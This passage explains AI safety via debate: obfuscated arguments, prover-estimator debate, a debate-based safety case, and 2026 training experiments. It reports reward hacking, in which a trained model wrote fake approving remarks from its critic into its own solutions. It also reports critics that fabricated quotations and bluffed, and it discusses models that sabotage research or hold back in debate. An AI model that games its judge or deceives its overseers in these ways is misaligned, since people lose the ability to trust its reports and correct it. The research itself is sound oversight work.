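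Training would push debaters towards objecting every time. A dishonest critic facing a sound argument has no real error to point out, so it loses nothing by saying the argument is too complex. Once judges uphold some of these objections, the model learns to make more of them, and the objection loses whatever value it had as evidence.

Making debaters give up points can sometimes stop this kind of behaviour. By December 2020, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate would pursue. If both wanted to do this, one was picked at random, and if neither did, the debate ended. Barnes explained the purpose to Filan with the example of a layperson listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. The layperson doesn't know whom to believe, but the physicists know which mistake is real. An honest debater can give up points several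 times because it will eventually expose the mistake and win back more than it lost, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

The fee relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, and neither knows this when the argument is obfuscated. An honest critic would be charged round after round and usually find nothing, just like a dishonest critic attacking a sound argument. Charging for the complexity objection itself wouldn't help either if the judge upheld honest and dishonest objections equally often, because any fee large enough to deter a dishonest debater would also deter an honest one.

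The rules also let the honest debater express partial knowledge as probabilities. If it knows that one of two claims is false but not which, it can give the first a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This is more exact than saying there must be a mistake somewhere. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, so debaters don't gain by claiming more certainty than they have.

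But accuracy is hard to reward when errors are rare. If an argument has one false step in 1,000, the honest critic gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives each a 99.99% chance. In 999 checks out of 1,000, the dishonest debater's figure is closer to the truth. The honest critic gains enough on the one false step to come out slightly ahead on average, but even occasional mistakes by the judge will easily wipe out that advantage.

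The judge can also ignore the debaters' advice and check steps at random. How much this helps depends on how many errors a false conclusion needs. The figures below are arithmetic, and they assume that the judge never makes a mistake in checking a step:

| An argument of 1,000 steps with a false conclusion | Chance that 20 random checks find an error |
|---|---|
| One step is wrong | 2% |
| 10% of the steps are wrong | 88% |

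Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, and then finds no error in 20 checks. If one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.5%. If a false conclusion requires 100 wrong steps, that confidence rises to 89%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be small, or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion false (a property known in later work on debate as "stability"). They believed that for many important decisions no such argument exists.

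### Accepting, rejecting or declaring no result

If the judge can't tell which objections are justified, the default verdict decides the debate. The table shows who wins when a debater objects to every long argument and the judge applies the same default each time.

| Default verdict | Only a flawed long argument is in dispute | Only a sound long argument is in dispute | Both sides have a long argument in dispute |
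|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Nobody: both arguments stand |
| Reject the argument | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Nobody: both arguments fail |
| Declare no result | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last column is the same under all three rules. When both sides rely on long arguments, changing the default from acceptance to rejection does not help the honest debater. The judge has to uphold one objection and overrule the other, which requires evidence about the arguments themselves.

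Under the first rule, a dishonest debater can force a draw in this way with an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also describes this problem.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay that looks for a case for debate without the usual reliance on decomposition, raises another problem with accepting by default: the judge must believe a debater's claims about huge computations until somebody disproves them, and must assume that at least one debater is honest. The essay calls this strange behaviour for a human judge and prefers a judge who assesses each claim on its merits, whether or not the debaters could justify it. It accepts that such a judge might settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, which is much less than the 2018 design promised.

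Rejecting by default works well when the honest debater has a short argument. The judge can check it, see that any complexity objection to it is wrong, and uphold the objection to the opponent's long one. The rule also gives honest debaters a reason to look for shorter arguments. But some true answers have no short argument, and for those the rule puts the whole burden on the honest debater.

The effects of declaring no result depend on the scoring. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", with the debaters either splitting the reward or getting none. If they split it evenly, a debater who expects to lose would prefer no result, and so has a reason to make the debate as confusing as it can.

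Punishing both debaters for an unclear debate would remove that reason, but it could also discourage an honest debater from pointing out a flaw. Kovařík, whom the essay quotes, imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debate is otherwise even and the debater's chance of winning rises to 55% if the judge isn't confused. The debater then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, the debater's expected result improves from 50% to 54.5%. If confusion means both debaters lose, the expected result falls to 49.5%, and the debater does better by keeping quiet.

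The essay proposed a different scoring system, in which players take turns attacking each other's latest statement. A player gains one point for an attack that convinces the judge, loses two points when the opponent's attack convinces the judge, and gets nothing for conceding. This should discourage weak attacks, since an attack is worth making only if the opponent has less than an even chance of refuting it. The essay's author later admitted to having little argument for preferring this system to ordinary zero-sum scoring. The system also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. If a bare complexity objection doesn't convince the judge, the honest critic scores nothing, just as it would by conceding, and the false argument stands.

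### Debating the objection itself

A reader of the post suggested that if the judge can't assess the objection alone, the debaters could argue about it in a second debate. Barnes and Christiano already had something similar for misleading arguments. In each round, a debater could turn from the individual claims to the question of which answer those claims better supported, given the answers so far. That helps when the claims are true but don't support the conclusion. In the formal-logic example, the claims imply the conclusion but one of them is false, so the critic would need a debate about how the whole argument was made.

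In that second debate, the honest debater could object that nobody would have reached the conclusion by the route the argument takes. This may be true, but it can also be true of an honest argument. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and instinct, and then has to justify the instinct or lay out a much longer argument without the shortcuts. The honest debater could also object that the opposing argument is long and that a flaw in any step could ruin it, but the honest arguments about icebergs had this weakness too.

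Barnes clarified in her reply that a dishonest argument can succeed without fooling the expert, as long as the expert can't explain to the judge why it looks wrong. The judge has no reason to trust an expert's feel for the subject, especially when a dishonest debater can claim the same.

An AI system might have the same difficulty with what it learned in training. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that adopted a rule of thumb because it had worked on all the data the model had seen. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it had worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge one of the figures. The debate would then continue on smaller and smaller portions of the data. But a model that uses its memory efficiently doesn't keep a record of how each rule performed on each example, so neither debater would know which figure to challenge.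 The second debate could then become too large to check for the same reason as the first.

Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows a layperson this confidence is justified. Sometimes every argument a layperson could follow is so long that the model itself couldn't find an error in it. At other times the model could find an error if there were one, but can't convince the judge that it could. In the second case a correct argument can be checked, and the honest debater loses only because it can't prove this to the judge.

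Barnes had some hope for simpler safeguards against manipulation. She told Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim used a dubious method of persuasion, and that separate monitors could watch for suspicious tactics and ban certain styles of argument. Such bans might work against the crude argument about RSA-2048, but a monitor would have more trouble with an argument designed to sound like an honest physicist's. For knowledge that comes from patterns in data, Barnes and Christiano looked to other methods, which would give people grounds to trust what a model had learned without verifying each answer in a debate.

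### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate begins, in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and then quote short passages from it. If the honest debater challenged a passage as unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that supported it. It couldn't keep inventing new sub-claims, because any support would have to be in the text already.

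The reply under the post was that this does work and is close to how debate might run in practice. The judge wouldn't have to read everything, because a machine learning model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws in every step of both arguments. In the formal-logic example, the model would check all 1,024 leaves, provided that a person could judge each one.

The drawback is that somebody has to write all those steps. Nobody could write out the tree behind the prime-counting debate. A tree with 20 levels of two-way splits has about a million leaves, which would exhaust a human reader but might be manageable for a computer.

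In its idealised form, this approach can settle the questions in MA, the class that Barnes and Christiano gave as the limit for debaters with only polynomial time. MA is named after Merlin, who supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, who doesn't trust him. Arthur checks the proof in polynomial time and may use random numbers to decide what to check. If the claim is true, Merlin has a proof that Arthur will accept at least two-thirds of the time. If it is false, Arthur accepts any supposed proof at most one-third of the time. Repeating the check makes mistakes much rarer.

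Random checks are useful in MA only if the proof is written so that they would reveal a false claim. Arthur can't make up for a missing proof, and he can't rely on an opponent to guide him through a proof too long for Merlin to write. Debate has much the same limit if the judge rejects every argument that nobody can check in full.

Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "quantitative limitation" because debate might still verify arguments much longer than a person could read, as long as they were small compared with the amount of computation used in training. The physics experiments were too few and too informal to show whether models could justify most of what they know in arguments of that length. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the search for a way around obfuscated arguments as active research.

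## 2024 to 2025: requiring the arguer to show that small errors do not matter

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved how much debate can achieve when debaters with limited computing power must write out their whole arguments. In 2025, they proposed a different rule for arguments too long to write out. The arguer must give an argument that holds up even if each of its parts is slightly in doubt, and the critic no longer has to find the flaw.

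### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2024 method is called doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions because of a misplaced comma, so every passage has to be right, but it would cost far too much to have lawyers read every draft the system produces in training. In its simplest form, the debate has three steps:

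1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can go through her steps until he finds a wrong one, because the method assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any step. Bob has no wrong step to point to if Alice is honest. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

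People don't always agree on whether a contract clause is clear, so the main theorem also covers judgements that vary. For these, Alice states the probability that a person would approve a step, and Bob can challenge that probability. The judge settles the challenge by asking for several human judgements of the same step.

Bob never needs a complexity objection in this kind of debate, because Alice's argument is valid only if she writes down every step, and Bob can then check each one. The drawback is that Alice can only defend answers for which she can produce a complete argument that humans can check.

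### Why the full argument can be too long

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same research, explains why this drawback can be too serious to accept. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find the relevant studies, judge each one, and discard those with clear methodological flaws. It may recognise a bad study almost at once by a learned rule of thumb, but justifying that rule to a person could take about as many steps as there were items in the training data.

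In principle, a person could follow any computation an AI system performs in small enough steps. A standard assumption in computer science implies that the number of steps would grow only polynomially, but that can still be far too many. If a person needs the square of the AI system's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

Recursion looks like the natural way to avoid writing out the full argument. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each of these breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument then has a million steps. If Bob picks one of the original 1,000 and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total.

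This shortcut fails for obfuscated arguments. If one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob must expand them all to be sure of catching Alice, which brings back the million steps.

The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. In the factoring example from 2020, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has a factor in a given range. The copy doesn't know the factors, but Bob does, so he can expose any false claim. If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to find a mistake in the original argument.

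Such a test would give a judge evidence about a complexity objection, because it would show whether the arguer could have checked its own argument. But Bob has to be able to make up problems that have known answers and look just like the problems in the debate. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is hard to reverse. For some puzzles of this type, making up a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one.

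A commenter also objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were known to be about equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state that condition usefully.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim down into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the method in plain language, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the full rules. A debate goes as follows:

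1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also offers a set of sub-claims that together settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. The computer draws "true" or "false" for each one as he goes, and he can take the earlier draws into account.
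4. The computer works out whether the claim would be true if all the draws were correct, and compares this with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from the second step.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draws. Alice again gains or loses according to whether she predicted the direction of Bob's error.

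Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's. Each round is worth several times as much as the one before, so a debater who exposes a lie late can make up for earlier losses.

In the older kind of recursive debate, Bob chose where to continue and lost if he chose badly. Here Alice chooses, and she gains only if she knows something about the sub-claim that Bob's probability doesn't reflect. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she has nothing to correct him on.

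### A pull request with a hidden bug

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another programmer usually reviews before it is accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first describe how the older kind of debate would handle a pull request. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coder traces through the function step by step. The reviewer disputes what a library function does in one step, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly look up which version it runs without reading the rest of the code.

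This works if the reviewer knows where the bug is. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a coder who puts everything into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the coder can say where they are.

Suppose the function has ten parts and both debaters know that exactly one is faulty. Alice claims that the code works, and Bob gives that a probability of zero. Alice then claims that each of the ten parts is correct. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being correct and adjusts his later answers to the earlier draws so that exactly one part always comes out faulty. His answers are therefore consistent with his view that the code as a whole doesn't work.

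Alice now has to find a mistake in these probabilities. She picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is fine and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is the faulty one and she loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If Alice said that 90% was too high, she would also break even. She could profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the bug is. She gets no reward at the start of the debate, because the draw never matches her claim that the code works.

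Bob's probabilities are in effect a complexity objection, a way for him to say that something is wrong but he can't tell where. Nobody has to rule on whether the objection is justified. Alice can answer it only by pointing to a wrong probability, and she gets nothing if she can't.

An honest coder can do better by supplying tests. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but if there are enough good tests, the code as a whole is very likely to work despite his doubts about each one.

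### Stability

Bob can make the same objection to a sound argument. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, and Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which. He again gives each step a 90% chance of being correct and the conclusion no chance. Alice knows that the step she picks is correct, so this time she gains 0.1 for certain. But Bob is off by 100 percentage points on the conclusion, and she has caught him in an error of only ten. If that step has ten steps of its own, he can spread his doubt over them in the same way and be off by only one point on each.

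Stability is the condition that prevents this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it with two numbers, ε and ρ. Suppose the correct probability for each sub-claim is *p*<sub>i</sub>, and Bob gives *q*<sub>i</sub> instead. A decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if, whenever every *q*<sub>i</sub> is within ε of *p*<sub>i</sub>, whatever the draws for the earlier sub-claims were,

|P<sub>p</sub>(the claim comes out true) − P<sub>q</sub>(the claim comes out true)| < ρε

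The first term is the chance that the claim is true under the correct probabilities, and the second is the chance that it is true under Bob's. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example of an argument in which Bob should believe the main claim with about 95% probability if he believes each sub-claim with 90% probability, so he doubts the main claim less than he doubts each sub-claim.

This definition does not account for correlated doubts. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three tests are reliable, and all three are. If Bob gives each test an independent 10% chance of being unreliable, the claim has only a 2.8% chance of failing. If he instead says that, for each pair of tests, there is a 5% chance that exactly those two are unreliable, each test still has a 10% chance of being unreliable, but the claim has a 15% chance of failing.

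Later proofs in the paper close this gap by using the overall chance that Bob gets each sub-claim wrong. If that chance is at most ε for every sub-claim, the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most ρε, however Bob's errors are correlated. The smallest ρ that works is the decomposition's fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few errors could reverse the conclusion. It is 1.5 for the three tests and 10 for the ten-step proof.

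The table shows how well Bob can hide a lie in each kind of argument. In both cases the conclusion is true and Bob says that it is certainly false. The percentages are the smallest error with which he can get away on the sub-claim where he is furthest from the truth, if the argument has the same structure at every level. (They are arithmetic based on the revised definition.)

| Levels of decomposition | Any two of three sub-claims are enough | All ten sub-claims must be true |
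|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.1% |

In the first kind of argument, Bob still has to tell a large lie after three levels, and the judge can catch it. In the second, he ends up saying that a true statement has a 99.9% chance of being true.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem is about an honest Alice. It requires her to know the correct answer to every sub-claim that could come up, and to have a stable decomposition. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, she can guarantee herself a certain average reward on nearly all of them, however much computing power Bob has. The average is over the computer's random draws. In the revised proofs, with *d* levels of decomposition, this reward is at least

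1 / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>

She can guarantee it because Bob can't keep up a lie without being caught. If he lies until the last round, human judgement exposes him. If he starts telling the truth before then, his new probabilities don't match his old ones, and Alice can predict the direction of the mismatch.

The soundness theorem is about an Alice who may be dishonest, and it doesn't need her decompositions to be stable. Whatever her strategy is, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward down to at most

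(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η

Here η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. For example, if ρ is 2 and there are three levels, an Alice who always tells the truth can earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. An Alice who is right about 80% of the questions can earn at most 0.05 plus η. The truthful Alice can therefore earn more as long as η is less than 0.0125.

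The same calculation shows why long proofs do badly. With ρ at 10 and three levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/10,000, even though the argument has just 1,000 statements at the lowest level. The margin η must be even smaller, and the computation Bob needs grows with 1/η².

Soundness holds on average over the questions used in training, so Alice can still win some debates with a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that such wins won't make dishonesty the better policy overall. That gives a model an incentive to be honest, but it would not reassure somebody who needed to rely on the result of one debate.

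The theorem also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him through a series of corrections, each of which makes Alice less able to tell his probabilities from the truth, and uses this construction to show that he is not much larger than Alice. Nobody could carry out the corrections in practice, because each one requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. Training would have to find Bob some other way.

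Bob also has to adapt to Alice, so her strategy must be fixed before his. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has already adapted to her.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two stronger AI models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. The training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing.

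Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and they say that the models' small size was not the only cause. Their experiment can't establish this, because they trained only small models, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also tried to meet the stability requirement by checking each final statement several times and taking a majority vote. Repeated checks reduce the judge's random mistakes, but they don't make an argument stable if it still fails when one of its steps is wrong. The result gives reason to doubt that the method will be easy to train, but little evidence about whether the theorem's conditions can be met.

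### Who has to prove what

The three kinds of debate ask for different things from the debater who makes an argument and the one who attacks it.

| Kind of debate | What the arguer must provide | What the critic must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | A new set of sub-claims whenever the critic challenges one | The false sub-claim at every split |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The whole argument, in steps a person can judge | One false step |
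| Prover-estimator debate | A stable decomposition, and the direction of an error in the critic's probabilities | Probabilities in which the arguer can't find an error |

Prover-estimator debate therefore moves much of the burden of proof from the critic, Bob, to the arguer, Alice. An honest Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but an honest Alice has to find a correct argument that doesn't depend on every detail being right.

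Some true claims will fail this requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. They accept this because they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain. In terms of the complexity objection, an argument that is too sensitive to small errors fails by default, even if it contains no errors.

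Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by collecting more evidence. If she has enough independent pieces of evidence for each judgement a person would have to make, she can replace the judgement with a majority vote over those pieces. Scientists do something similar when they leave one study at a time out of a meta-analysis to see whether the conclusion changes.

But this brings back a risk of accepting false claims. Suppose 20 studies support a drug and all of them use the same faulty dataset. The vote looks overwhelming even though it rests on a single piece of evidence, and the debate may reward Alice for a false conclusion. The rules of the debate provide no way to detect this, so somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a human judge could determine that. The assurance that instability affects only usefulness doesn't extend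 to arguments made stable in this way.

Extra evidence also gives Bob more to compute. The bound on his computation grows at least fourfold with each sub-claim added to a split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. The proof therefore keeps the number of sub-claims per split fixed, however long the question is.

### How much the result solved

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that rely on decomposition. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

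Barnes's main objection was that the original problem was about completeness, meaning how to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting the honest ones that look the same. She wrote that the new method doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. As she understood the definition of stability, it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

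The factoring example shows what she meant. A prover who used the dishonest argument about ranges would now gain nothing, which is an improvement on 2020. But a single wrong step would also ruin the honest debater's proof that the test for composite numbers works, so the honest debater would have trouble winning.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. According to the post, the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, was less ready to agree. He asked whether Barnes had known all along that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, and suggested that this would be significant news to most people familiar with the problem.

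They disagree more about what people already believed than about the theorem. The result is an advance even if Barnes is right, because failing to reward some true answers only makes a training method less useful, whereas rewarding false answers makes it dangerous. The size of the advance depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One was that it might rarely come up, either because her recipe for building obfuscated arguments on any subject might not work or because honest debaters might usually have a short, stable argument available. She allowed that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that has learned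 to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may be right about what a sentence means but have no compact argument for it that a person could follow.

The other possibility is a debate that lets the judge tell whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. Their mathematical concepts would let them find a flaw in the proof about the test, but not in the argument about ranges. The judge could then uphold a complexity objection to the argument about ranges and overrule the same objection to the proof. Prover-estimator debate doesn't test for this difference, since it measures only how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim.

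Pfau suggested a way to study how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

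One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same rules of thumb, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob. He thought letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or her context would help keep them equal. Another commenter imagined judges who always find gloomy claims less probable than cheerful ones, and suspected that Alice could exploit this in choosing her sub-claims. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a serious problem. It can make the conclusion wrong even if somebody checks the entire argument, and a better debate can correct it only in some cases.

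### What the safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published a month before the prover-estimator paper, outlines one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company. It addresses the danger that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The tasks would take a person about 5 to 15 days, so nobody could check every result in full. The company would train the system through debate to make it honest and continue the training while using it.

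The sketch has prover-estimator debate in mind and relies on it for two properties: both debaters do best by being honest, and this remains true when their computing power is realistic. It then needs four further claims to hold:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the system.
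4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments would do the most damage to the second claim, since a debater who could win with them would have no reason to be honest. The fourth claim makes it acceptable that soundness holds only on average. A low average error rate would not be enough in a setting where one wrong answer could be disastrous.

The sketch also assumes that human judgements are reliable enough and that the debaters don't hold back. A model might avoid using a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. In a prover-estimator debate, an estimator could hold back by giving high probabilities to sub-claims it has reason to doubt. The theorem guarantees that a Bob who can stop a dishonest Alice exists, but this doesn't help if the model playing Bob doesn't try to stop her. The researchers did not know how to rule this out and did not think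 anyone could yet make a strong safety case along these lines.

The sketch says that the debate "will simply return no answer" to a question that has no stable argument, but the published rules have no step that does this. Every debate ends with a score for Alice, and an honest Alice with an unstable argument may get the same low score as a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that operators can compare her average score with a known threshold to see whether training has worked. But an average over many questions doesn't show which answers lacked a stable argument, so the company would need another rule for deciding when to withhold an answer.

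## Mid-2026: how trained critics and judges treat objections that are hard to check

In 2026, researchers trained capable language models to criticise each other's answers, and studied how weaker models and people judge such criticism. The experiments show what critics learn when they are rewarded only for winning, and which judges they can fool. However, no critic in these experiments could win just by declaring an argument too complex to check.

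### Training with and without a critic

When an AI judge supplies the rewards in training, a model can learn to please the judge instead of doing the task well. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic reduces it. The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. They knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

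Alice writes a solution, and Bob, played by the same model, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both can first reason privately at any length. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays the same throughout training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with the correct answers in place of the judge.

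| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge model solved 66.7% of these problems by itself. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but the gain was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain that gain is, because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

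The more important difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This matters most on tasks where nobody knows the answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write fake comments from Bob or the judge into her own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one by one, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128. She assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, though the secretary might already have typed it or might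 receive it later in the afternoon. Her solution included an invented remark saying that Bob could find no flaws. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer, although one sentence about letter 9 would have exposed the mistake.

### What Bob learned

Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did. His most effective critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. He also complained about the wording of problems, such as not saying whether the numbers were real or complex, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes.

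Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for Bob. In one, they told him to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. In the other, they told him never to suggest that a solution was correct, even if he could find no flaw, because he might have missed one. They also told him to point the judge to the part that deserved the most attention. After training that rewarded him for winning, Bob behaved the same way under both sets, so the instruction to be honest had no lasting effect.

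The second set of instructions comes close to allowing a complexity objection, since Bob can object without knowing of a flaw. But he must still give the judge a specific place to check, and there is no default verdict if the judge finds nothing there.

The judge's instructions included something closer to a default verdict. Alice could use standard undergraduate mathematics freely, but if she relied on an advanced theorem without a complete proof, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect, even if the theorem was true and her answer was correct. This rule is easier to apply than one about complexity, because the judge can see whether a proof is there and Alice can comply by adding one. The rule applied both with and without Bob, so comparing the two conditions doesn't show whether it helped.

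Bob also bluffed. In one problem about a geometric sequence, Alice correctly found that *x* could be 64 or 1/4. Bob claimed that her treatment of a special case was contradictory and ruined the solution. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with Alice.

A weaker judge did much worse. When the team took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to make up quotations and accuse Alice of misreading the problem. The judge often accepted his claims, although it could have refuted them by checking the text. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy with this judge nearly to what it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, even though she used part of the extra turn to write in capital letters and make accusations of her own.

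In another experiment, Bob learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones reasonably well when his reward depended on his own verdict on Alice's answer, but he improved only slowly when it depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely. An honest critic can evidently recognise that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, even in competition maths.

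### Why the critiques had a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think Bob has a clear advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution after seeing it, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make.

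Bob doesn't have to be honest. The developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they want Bob to attack it as hard as a defence lawyer would, even if that means lying. Unlike rewarding whichever debater tells the truth, this approach tolerates unfair criticism as long as Alice's answers get better, and a solution that survives such criticism has passed a hard test. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton were disappointed that Bob used this freedom to write in bold and capitals and insist that the judge had to rule against Alice. They also worry that the word limit keeps him from explaining a subtle flaw.

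### Judges who repeat criticism instead of checking it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges without training any of the models. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the proposer argued.

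The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
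| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
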